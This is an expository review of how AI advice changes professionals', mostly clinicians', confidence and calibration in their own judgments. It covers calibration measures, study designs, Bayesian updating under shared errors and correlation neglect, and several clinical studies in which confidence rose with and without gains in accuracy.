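# How AI assistance changes experts' confidence in their own judgments

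## What confidence in a judgment is and how it is checked

Professionals increasingly make judgments with advice from AI systems. A radiologist may read an X-ray on which software has marked a possible tumour, or a lawyer may start from a chat assistant's draft. Data labellers, who sort examples to train a model, often see the label another model would choose. The advice can change a person's answer, their confidence in it, or both. A doctor may keep the same diagnosis but become more confident in it, or switch to a better diagnosis but be too confident in it.

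People's confidence in a judgment affects what they do next. A radiologist who feels certain closes the case, while one who has doubts orders another scan or asks a colleague. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals for combining people with AI that depend on confidence more directly, by giving each decision to the human or the AI, whichever is more confident. This works only if both report a confidence that matches how often they are right.

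Most of the experts studied are clinicians, and many experiments used online participants with no relevant expertise, so it matters who took part in each study.

### Confidence, trust and self-assessment

Confidence is a person's stated estimate of how likely their answer is to be right, given as a probability or on a rating scale. It applies to a single answer, so a person can have different confidence in an unaided judgment, made before or without seeing AI output, and an assisted judgment, made after seeing it.

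Trust in the AI is how reliable a person thinks the system is, and it is separate from confidence in their own judgment. A radiologist can think highly of the software and still doubt their own reading of the film, or the reverse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those who trusted generative AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate and steer what the AI produced. A single questionnaire item about "confidence when using AI" would not have separated these two relationships.

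The workers' self-confidence in that survey was also a belief about their general ability, not confidence in a particular answer. A person's estimate of their total score is different from confidence in a particular answer too. Koch reports an experiment in which 246 people used a language model to help solve logic problems of the kind found in law school admission tests, which require no professional expertise. They scored about 3 points above a baseline norm but overestimated their own total scores by about 4 points. This result doesn't show how confident they were in each answer, because someone might report 80% confidence on each of twenty questions, which implies about sixteen correct answers, and still guess that they got thirteen right. A doctor's general sense of their own skill is not a good stand-in either. *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review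 written for radiology training, reports that physicians' views of their abilities correlate only weakly with outside assessments.

### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and the share of their answers that are right. If a well-calibrated person gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. One answer can't show whether someone is calibrated, because 80% confidence may have been reasonable even if the answer was wrong. Checking calibration takes many answers and an independent way to find out which were right, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

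Suppose that a person gives N answers. For answer i, let pᵢ be the stated confidence, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure compares two averages:

Overconfidence = average of pᵢ − average of yᵢ

Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives a positive result for overconfidence and a negative result for underconfidence. However, opposite errors cancel in this measure. Suppose a person gives half their answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, then gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 80% of those right. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the result is zero, even though their confidence was 20 points too high in the first half and 20 points too low in the second.

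Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence. Bin k holds nₖ answers with average confidence cₖ, and a share aₖ of them is right:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

For the person just described, ECE is 0.20. The measure also has problems, because it depends on where the researcher draws the bins and because in small samples it is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated person. If someone gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and each has a 70% chance of being right, chance alone will move the percentage they get right away from 70 by an average of nearly 4 points.

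Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 if every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one. A person can have perfect resolution and poor calibration, as would a doctor who says 60% on every correct diagnosis and 55% on every mistake.

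The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the Brier score, a right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The score combines accuracy, calibration and resolution into one number, which is convenient for ranking people but can hide which of the three has changed.

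### One reader, a hundred cases

An invented example shows how AI advice can change these measures. Working unaided, a reader gives 100 answers, all at 70% confidence, and gets 70 right. With AI advice, the reader gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives the other 40 at 70% confidence and gets 27 right.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 72% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 82% |
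| Overconfidence | 0 points | 10 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Resolution (0.5 = none) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.214 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) with assistance is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.675| = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Nearly all of it comes from the 60 answers given at 90% confidence. A calibrated reader would have got about 54 of those right, and bad luck is very unlikely to explain a score of only 45. At 70% confidence, the reader got 27 of 40 right, close to the expected 28.

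So the reader has become more accurate and worse calibrated. The Brier score barely registers this, because the two changes nearly cancel. If A is overall accuracy, and all answers in a bin carry the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = A(1 − A) + Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − A)²

The first part falls from 0.210 to about 0.202 because the reader is right more often. The second, which measures miscalibration, rises from 0 to about 0.014. The third, a version of resolution, subtracts only about 0.001. The AI made this reader more accurate, but the inflated confidence more than cancelled that gain. If the reader had said 75% and 67.5% instead of 90% and 70%, the same 72 right answers would have given a Brier score of 0.200, better than the unaided 0.210.

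### What a rating from 1 to 5 can show

Checking calibration requires confidence stated as a probability. Many clinical studies instead ask for a rating, typically from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers. If a reader's average rating rises from 3.4 to 4.1 with AI, the reader has become more confident, but the ratings don't show whether the reader was underconfident before and is now about right, or was about right before and is now overconfident. A researcher could treat a 4 as 80%, but the calibration result would then depend on the researcher's conversion rather than on a probability the reader gave.

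*AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which physicians received diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. When the advice was labeled as AI, radiologists' mean confidence in their final diagnosis was 0.32 points higher on a 7-point scale, and their accuracy was 3.41% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. We can't tell from the ratings whether the radiologists were overconfident, because nobody knows what level of confidence would have been right for them to begin with.

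Ratings can still show resolution within one person's answers, because they rank those answers by confidence. Comparing people is harder, because one doctor's 4 may be another's 3. *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation* found that confidence and accuracy rose together and that radiology residents scored highest on both, but cautions that its subjective 5-point scale limits comparison among physicians.

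In some studies, experts instead estimate how likely it is that a disease is present. That estimate has to be converted into confidence in their judgment. A radiologist who puts the chance of a torn ligament at 10%, and so reports the ligament as intact, is 90% confident in that answer.

### Overconfidence before any AI arrives

Experts can be badly overconfident on hard cases without any AI. *Metacognitive Processes in Radiologic Decision-Making* (Bercovich and Ackerman, 2026) examined how clinicians judge their own readings of bone X-rays. According to *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), a news report by Tzur Gueta (2026) on the Israeli site ynet, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, decided whether each of 48 hospital X-rays showed a bone tumour or normal bones. The report mentions no AI advice in the task. On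 the hard films, about 37% of the diagnoses were right, while confidence was about 80%, an overconfidence of about 43 points.

With only two possible answers, a coin toss would be right half the time, so at 37% the hard films must have misled people. If the researchers graded difficulty by how many participants got a film wrong, part of the gap comes from the sorting itself. The numbers also combine radiologists with other clinicians, so they give little indication of how far off the radiologists were on their own. Still, the direction agrees with earlier work. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical…* cites evidence that clinicians' calibration is poor and gets worse as cases get harder, and notes that clinicians rarely receive feedback on their wrong diagnoses. Without feedback, it's hard to see how they would learn how often they are right when they feel 80% confident.

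A study that measured confidence only with AI assistance could show a lot of overconfidence but not whether the AI had caused any of it.

### Designs that can pin a change on the AI

In the most direct design, people give an answer, see the AI's output, and can then revise their answer. Researchers can compare each person's judgments before and after seeing the output, and can detect when someone keeps their answer but becomes more or less sure of it. The drawback is that the first answer may influence the second, because people who have just committed to a diagnosis may defend it. In many workplaces, the AI's output is on the screen from the start, so people don't have to commit to an answer before seeing it.

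Separate groups avoid this. AuntMinnie's *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* describes a trial in which 93 radiologists at six centres estimated bone age from hand X-rays. Examinations were randomly assigned, and 739 were read without AI and 792 with it. Because the assignment was random, the average difference between the two arms can be attributed to the AI, within the limits of chance. The trial does not show how the AI changed any single judgment, because no radiologist read the same examination both with and without it. If a radiologist reads in both arms, habits picked up from the AI can also affect the unaided readings.

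In a crossover study, every reader judges the same cases with and without AI, usually some weeks apart, and half the readers start with the AI. This design cancels out differences between readers and any general effect of going second. Memory of the cases can still affect the results, and the AI may have a lasting effect on confidence. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was gone. Readers who began with the AI might therefore carry some of its confidence into their unaided session, which would shrink the measured effect.

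Some studies look like crossovers but keep the sessions in a fixed order. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Radiomics Boosts Bone Tumour Classification*, seven radiologists classified knee tumours and recorded their confidence, then read the same cases again four weeks later with a model's output and a summary of the image features that had driven it. The researchers shuffled the cases, which guards against effects of case order within a session. But everyone had the AI second, so a rise in confidence could also come from practice or from vaguely remembering the images.

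Li and colleagues had 270 online participants complete 40 income-prediction tasks alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The last stage lets them test whether an effect lasts after people stop using the AI. But all six experimental groups used the AI in the middle stage, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the AI's influence with that of practice.

Several of these designs lack a second reading without AI, even though looking again changes judgments by itself. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* uses data from 13 radiologists and chiropractors who repeatedly judged X-rays of the lower spine, giving a verdict and a confidence rating each time. "Inconsistency" in the title refers to differences between one expert's judgments of the same material. Also, if a researcher selects the cases in which people were least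 sure at first, confidence in those cases will tend to be higher the second time whatever happens in between, because some of the low ratings were momentary.

The remedy is to ask some readers, or every reader on some randomly chosen cases, to look again for as long and revise in the same way, with no AI output on the screen. The effect of the AI is then the difference between two changes:

Effect on confidence = (assisted − first reading) − (second unaided reading − first reading)

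If average confidence rises from 70% to 78% after AI advice, and from 70% to 75% after a second look alone, only 3 of the 8 points are due to the AI. Studies need to make the same subtraction for accuracy, because a second look can also correct mistakes. A study that credits those corrections to the AI will make the extra confidence look more justified than it was.

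## How far AI advice should move an expert's confidence

Comparing judgments made with and without AI can show how far the advice moved an expert's confidence, but not how far it should have. Someone who knows how often the expert and the AI are each right, and how often they make the same mistake, can calculate that exactly using probability theory.

Suppose an expert has to decide whether X-rays show a fracture, a task with two possible answers. The expert is right in 75% of cases and states 75% confidence every time, so the expert is calibrated. An AI is right in 80% of cases and gives only a verdict, with no probability. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not the expert is. Out of every 100 cases, on average, both are right in 60 (0.75 × 0.80) and both are wrong in 5 (0.25 × 0.20). Because there are only two possible answers,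 they agree in all 65 of these cases. The expert is right in 60 of the 65, so when the AI agrees, the expert's confidence should rise to about 92%. They disagree in the other 35 cases, and the expert is right in 15 of them, so when the AI disagrees, the expert's confidence should fall to about 43%.

The expert's confidence should therefore rise from 75% to 92% if the AI agrees and fall to 43% if it disagrees. The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. Confidence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 1, and its disagreement divides them by four, to 3 to 4. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

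### Shared mistakes

The expert and the AI are unlikely to make independent errors when they assess the same image, because a faint fracture is hard for both to detect. For example, each could be as accurate as before, but both could be wrong in 12% of cases instead of 5%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 67% |
| Only the expert right | 15% | 8% |
| Only the AI right | 20% | 13% |
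| Both wrong | 5% | 12% |
| They agree | 65% | 79% |
| Expert right, given agreement | 92% | 85% |
| Expert right, given disagreement | 43% | 38% |

Agreement should raise the expert's confidence less here because the AI now agrees with 12 of every 25 wrong answers the expert gives, up from 5. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the expert is right by about 1.9 instead of 4. If the AI copied the expert, the two would always agree, and the expert's confidence should stay at 75%.

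Frequent agreement can therefore be misleading. An expert who gets no feedback might know that the AI is right 80% of the time and notice that it agrees with them in 79% of cases. If they assumed that their errors were independent of the AI's, they would calculate their own accuracy as about 98%, when it is really 75%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays, with reference diagnoses supplied by five chest specialists. Among patients with the same reference diagnosis, radiologists who had not seen the AI's output still gave higher probabilities of disease where the AI did, so their errors tended to match the AI's. An expert's certainty gives little protection against these shared errors. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) argues that people's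 confidence rises with how widely others share their answer, not with its accuracy. When an image misleads most readers, an expert may feel sure of the wrong diagnosis, and an AI trained on those readers' labels may well agree.

### Why average confidence should not rise if the answers stay the same

In the example with shared errors, suppose the expert keeps every original answer and adjusts only the confidence. The average afterwards is:

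0.79 × 85% + 0.21 × 38% = 75%

That is where the expert started, and with independent errors the result is the same: 0.65 × 92% + 0.35 × 43% = 75%. It holds for any kind of AI output. Let s stand for what the AI shows in a case, whether a verdict, a probability or a marked region of an image. A calibrated expert reports the probability that the original answer is right given s, and averaging over everything the AI might show gives:

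Σₛ P(s) × P(right | s) = P(right)

The AI's output can't change how many of the expert's original answers were right, so calibrated confidence in those answers must average to the share that were right. But the expert can now better distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, because the answers now at 85% confidence are right more often than those at 38%.

If an expert's answers don't change, a general rise in confidence is justified only if the expert was underconfident before. For example, an expert who is right 75% of the time can justifiably raise their average confidence from 65% to 75%, but no higher.

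The rule applies to all of an expert's cases together. This matters when interpreting studies of confidence-only changes, such as a mammogram reader keeping a verdict but reporting more confidence in it. When experts switch some answers after the AI disagrees, most of the answers they keep are ones the AI supported, and their confidence in those should go up. A researcher who looked only at the unchanged answers would therefore see confidence rise even in a perfectly calibrated expert.

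Rating scales can also inflate reported confidence. If the lowest rating means "I'm guessing", an expert who keeps an answer can't report less than 50%. In the example, this limit alone would raise the average from 75% to 77.5%. A radiologist might still call a patient back when that answer has only a 38% chance of being right, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm.

### Experts who change their answers

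When the expert does switch, their average confidence can justifiably rise by exactly as much as their accuracy. With shared errors, an expert who adopts the AI's answer at every disagreement is right in 80% of cases (67% where both were right and 13% where only the AI was), a gain of five points. Their confidence should be 85% in the answers they keep and 62% in those they switch to, which averages 80%.

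This expert does no better than the AI alone, since switching at every disagreement amounts to copying it. To beat the AI, the expert has to know which of their answers are likely to be right. Suppose again that errors are independent, and that the expert's 75% accuracy comes from equal numbers of easy cases, where they are right 90% of the time, and hard ones, where they are right 60% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time on both. If it disagrees on an easy case, the expert should keep their answer but lower their confidence from 90% to 69%. If it disagrees on a hard case, the expert should switch and put 73% on the AI's answer. Overall accuracy is then 85%, higher than either achieves alone, and a ten-point rise in average confidence is justified.

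An expert who reported 90% confidence in every case would lose this gain, because one dissenting AI verdict would only lower their confidence to 69% and they would never switch. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise beliefs after AI recommendations, raises the same concern. If confident participants rely more on their own first assessment, miscalibration reduces the value of even informative advice.

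### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose the expert who shares errors with the AI does this, and reports 92% confidence when the AI agrees and 43% when it disagrees. If the expert never changes an answer, average confidence rises to 82% while accuracy stays at 75%. Correlation neglect is therefore one way AI advice can cause an unjustified rise in overall confidence.

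In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a physician who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already accounts for key test results, and so counts those results twice. Extra information never makes decisions worse on average for a person who reasons correctly, but Amin and colleagues proved that an informative AI can make them worse for someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

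A later model by much the same team, from Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, gives the size of the correction. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the expert already has. If the two are equally capable, the right combination is:

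combined log-odds = (expert's log-odds + AI's log-odds) / (1 + λ)

Suppose an expert and an AI each put 80% on the same answer. If their evidence doesn't overlap, the expert should move to 94%. If the expert already had half of the AI's evidence, they should move to 86%, and if they already had all of it, they should stay at 80%.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, and also to have given it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues asked them for the probability of disease with and without the AI's probabilities, then tested which model of belief revision best fitted their answers. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists assumed independence and gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88. Someone who used independent evidence fully would give both a weight of 1. At a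 weight of 0.26, an AI prediction that should multiply the odds of disease by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4.

Underweighting the AI's predictions can't alone explain the results, because it would only make radiologists change their estimates too little. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own on average, when correct updating would have lowered it. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The study is the best available evidence on how experts combine AI advice with their own judgment, although Agarwal and colleagues did not register the comparison of models in advance.

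The two errors can cancel out in an average. With the radiologists' weights, the expert in the example with shared errors ends up 79% confident when the AI agrees and 65% confident when it disagrees. Average confidence is 76%, which is almost exactly right for someone who keeps every answer. But confidence after disagreement should be 38%, so the expert is 27 points too confident when the AI disagrees.

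Non-experts also underweight AI advice. Kong and colleagues analysed 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a chatbot's response. The workers gave the AI about a quarter of the justified weight, but their accuracy still rose from 61% to 82%. Kong and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that the workers ignored overlap entirely, but couldn't determine how much of it they noticed. The estimated overlap was only 7% for one AI and 13% for the other, so ignoring it would have done the workers little harm. The estimates come from the workers' final answers, not from a second confidence rating.

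Double counting can occur even when a formula, rather than a person, combines the judgments. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied formulas that merge a person's answer with a model's probability, rather than advice given to a person. They proved that a formula that assumes independence gives the wrong probability even if the model's own probability is perfect. Suppose a model has used all the information in an image and gives an 80% probability of a fracture. A person who is right 75% of the time looks at the same image and agrees. The formula returns 92%, but the right figure is still 80%, because the person added no information. When Nalisnick and colleagues combined image classifiers with labels from 145 people, the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined predictions. Double counting can also occur when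 raters vote after all seeing the same AI's suggestion.

### More information and more discussion

Unjustified rises in confidence are much older than AI. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 judges the life history of a real patient in four instalments. Eight were clinical psychologists, and the rest were psychology students, most of them graduates. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions and stated their confidence. Between the first and last instalments, accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Because the judges could change their answers, a calibrated group's confidence could have risen by about two points, but theirs rose by 20 and was already too high after the first instalment.

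Oskamp's study used one patient and a small group of judges, and guessing alone would have scored 20%. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* later pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians judged mental health or psychological questions, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was weakest where clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did.

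Talking to other people has a similar effect. In Heath and Gonzalez (1995), *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, people discussed a question and then made a final decision alone. Those predicting sports results became more confident after talking, but their accuracy, calibration and resolution did not improve. In studies that used dilemmas about taking risks, people often kept their choice and were no less confident, even when all their partners disagreed with them.

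If people were mainly collecting information from each other, disagreement should have moved them. Heath and Gonzalez suggest that discussion raises confidence because it makes people explain their choice, which makes the choice feel better founded. In their third study, a test they describe as preliminary, people became more confident after working alone to build a case for their position. An expert who reads an AI's verdict and thinks up reasons for their own answer might become more confident in the same way, whatever the verdict was.

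Disagreement is less common than agreement, so each disagreement should change an expert's confidence more. In the example with shared errors, agreement should add 10 points in 79% of cases and disagreement should subtract 37 points in the other 21%, so the changes cancel out on average. An expert who makes the full upward change but only half the downward one ends up with an average confidence of 79%, which is four points too high.

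People can be right to respond more strongly to agreement than to disagreement. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) had 16 pairs of male volunteers judge which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Each man bet privately on his answer, and then the pair agreed on a joint answer and a joint bet. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them. Joint accuracy also rose more with agreement than it fell with disagreement. The pairs could change their answers, and when they disagreed they chose the right one far more often than chance. For the private answers, which couldn't be changed, disagreement was a stronger sign of error than agreement was of success, as the arithmetic for unchanged answers predicts.

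Those pairs made good use of their disagreements with each other, but pairs may be less willing to listen to outsiders. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes a study in which people working in pairs would have made significantly more accurate estimates if they had yielded to outside input.

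## Clinicians who grew surer without becoming more accurate

Oskamp's judges became much more confident as they read more about a patient, but hardly any more accurate. Something similar happened to ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, when they reread mammograms with an AI's output. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) first had the residents, who all had between 3 and 12 months' experience of breast imaging, read 112 examinations without AI. The examinations covered 223 breasts, so the ten residents produced 2,230 readings.

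For each breast, the residents chose a category from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 means probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they assessed the same breasts again with the help of a commercial program, which rated the level of suspicion as none, low, medium or high and marked suspicious areas. They could also see their earlier category and confidence rating and keep or change either one.

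The residents changed their category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence rating in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with high confidence (a rating of 4 or 5) went from 70.0% to 81.3%, an increase of 250 readings. Two experienced breast radiologists had agreed on a reference category for every breast. The residents' exact agreement with it went from 46.6% to 47.6%, an increase of about 22 readings that was not statistically significant.

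Exact agreement is a strict standard, though. A resident who puts a normal breast in category 2 instead of 1 counts as wrong, even though the patient's care would probably be the same. Whether the reader calls a breast suspicious matters more, and the residents improved on this measure. With AI, they put 82.3% of the breasts that the experts found suspicious in category 4 or 5, up from 72.0%, while their agreement on the other breasts stayed at 93.8%. The percentages imply that the experts found about 30 breasts suspicious, which makes about 300 readings across the ten residents. The residents agreed with the experts on about 216 of these without AI and 247 with it.

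That is a real gain on the cases that matter most, but suspicious breasts were a small part of the set. Across all readings, agreement on whether a breast was suspicious rose only from 90.9% to 92.3%. Cîrlig and colleagues also had no biopsy results, so the study can't show whether the residents found more cancers or just came closer to the experts' opinion.

### Reassurance from software that found nothing

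In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but not their category. They had to give a reason for every change. For 83.4% of these changes, the reason was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment, and for 5.5% it was that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked. When they changed the category, the two reasons were about equally common, at 32.4% and 36.6%. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that confidence-only changes attributed to trust may reflect "passive reassurance" instead of a fresh look at the image.

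The reasons the residents gave are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The residents had only three options: an overlooked finding, trust in the AI over their initial judgment, and "other/unclear". None of these fits a resident who became surer because the software agreed with them, which can be a good reason for more confidence. Such a resident might well have chosen the option about trust.

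Subtracting the category changes from all the changes also shows that the AI had reported no findings in 200 of the 325 readings where only confidence changed. Even if all the overlooked findings came from the other 125 readings, they would explain only 14% of the changes there. So most residents who became surer still weren't reacting to something new in the image, but the 5.5% figure makes this look more extreme than it was.

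The rule on average confidence implies that a general rise in confidence with so few changed answers is justified only if the residents were underconfident at the start. With a few months' experience, they may well have been, but ratings from 1 to 5 can't show whether they were.

Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the rise in confidence to the AI alone, because the residents never did a second reading without it. Most of the changes were to readings the residents had been unsure about. They changed the category, the confidence rating or both in 76.7% of readings they had first rated 1 for confidence, compared with 5.3% of those they had rated 5. Some of these changes would probably have happened on a second reading without the AI.

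### Trainees and trained clinicians

Trainees may be especially open to this kind of reassurance. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that underlines the sentences in a child's medical notes that match the official criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Each clinician read the notes of four real children, two with the program's output and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. About half of the clinicians had completed their medical training. The study is a small preprint that reports both 21 and 22 participants, though its total of 84 decisions matches 21 clinicians making four each.

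The clinicians made the right decision 57.1% of the time with the program (24 of 42 decisions) and 66.7% of the time without it (28 of 42), a difference well within chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1.33 with the program and 1.09 without it. Leroy and colleagues describe the clinicians as significantly more confident with the program, but the p-value was .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. That p-value is also approximate, because their test treated the 84 decisions as independent although each clinician made four of them.

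Nearly all of the rise in confidence came from the trainees, who averaged 0.70 without the program and 1.15 with it. The trained clinicians averaged 1.45 without it and 1.50 with it. Neither group was more accurate with the program. The difference between the two groups' increases in confidence wasn't statistically significant, so it may not appear in a larger study.

Leroy and colleagues deliberately included two children for whom the program's suggestion was wrong. Trainees made the right decision 11 times out of 16 when the program was right and 0 out of 4 when it was wrong. For trained clinicians, the figures were 9 out of 16 and 4 out of 6. The trainees seem to have followed the program while the trained clinicians mostly relied on their own judgment, but this is based on only ten decisions made with wrong advice. Both groups did worse than they would have by always following the program,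 which was right in 32 of the 42 decisions (76%).

Clinicians were no less confident when the program's suggestion was wrong, averaging 1.40, than when it was right, averaging 1.31. In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism. Four of the six clinicians who saw the program's contrary suggestion got this case wrong, as did three of the six who read the notes without it. The program may have encouraged clinicians to skim past the sentence, though many would have missed it anyway.

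*From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* reviews several studies in which AI help was associated with higher confidence, with the largest gains among less experienced clinicians. In one of these studies, on melanoma, explanations made clinicians surer but no more accurate. However, less experienced clinicians often have more to gain in accuracy too, so a bigger rise in their confidence is not a bad sign in itself. In a randomised trial that the review describes, physicians who weren't skin specialists diagnosed 53.9% of cases correctly with AI and 43.8% without.

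### When accuracy rises too

In several larger studies, confidence and accuracy did rise together. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 people in Sweden (33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training in general practice and 78 medical students). Participants diagnosed each eardrum as normal, as acutely infected, or as having fluid behind it without acute infection, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

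Straight afterwards, the participants saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. They didn't know that one of the researchers had made these up, giving the highest probability to the right diagnosis for 18 images and to a wrong one for 3.

Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, and average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2. The article's count of individual decisions gives an assisted accuracy of about 70%, which is still a clear gain. But as in Craiova, nobody reviewed the cases a second time without the AI.

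On the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25% while average confidence stayed at 3.2. Nobody can be expected to be calibrated on images selected because the advice was wrong, since a participant who reasonably believed the AI was good would follow it on some of them and feel fairly sure. On the 18 images with right advice, confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3. Confidence didn't rise when the advice was wrong, so participants may have noticed that something didn't fit.

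Experience gave less protection than Hedman and colleagues suggest when they conclude that wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced physicians. Among physicians with at least 11 years of clinical work, accuracy on those three images fell from 56% to 36%, about as large a drop as the medical students', from 35% to 17%.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed up to ten complex written cases. One group worked without AI. Participants in the other group gave their own diagnoses, saw suggestions from the language model GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. The AI group had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, and their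 median confidence was 7 instead of 6.

Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group had the right diagnosis in only 25.4% of cases, well below the separate group that got no help. Perhaps people put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. A before-and-after comparison within the AI group would have put the gain at 32 points instead of 20. Studies without a comparison group, like the ones in Craiova and Sweden, could have the same problem.

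Wrong suggestions rarely misled participants in this trial. Of 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Participants more often failed to use correct suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in 85 of 178 cases. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The trial is good evidence that specialists can become both surer and more accurate with AI advice, but a median can't show whether confidence rose on the answers that were right.

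### More right answers, more confident mistakes

AI advice can improve accuracy and average calibration while making confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave three written cases to 68 medical students in Germany. All could use books and websites, and half could then also consult ChatGPT-4o. The students with ChatGPT gave the right main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. Their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the others.

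If a confidence rating of 7 out of 10 counts as 70%, the students without ChatGPT were overconfident by 28 points, and those with it were underconfident by 7. The pattern was similar within the second group, who first answered without ChatGPT. After they used it, their confidence rose by 18 points and their accuracy by about 31, so on average the increase in confidence was justified.

In the control group, which did not use ChatGPT, higher confidence went with more correct diagnoses. The same was true of the other group's first answers, which the students gave before using ChatGPT. After they used it, Roemer and colleagues detected no relationship between confidence and accuracy. This result is based on only about a hundred answers, but the margin of error rules out a relationship as strong as the one in the control group.

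One of the three cases suggests a possible cause. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students diagnosed her correctly before consulting ChatGPT. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that starts in childhood, and afterwards only 52.9% of the students were right. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for that disease and kept their original, correct answer. Each student saw only three cases, so this misleading one made up a third of the data, and the loss of resolution might be smaller over a wider range of patients.

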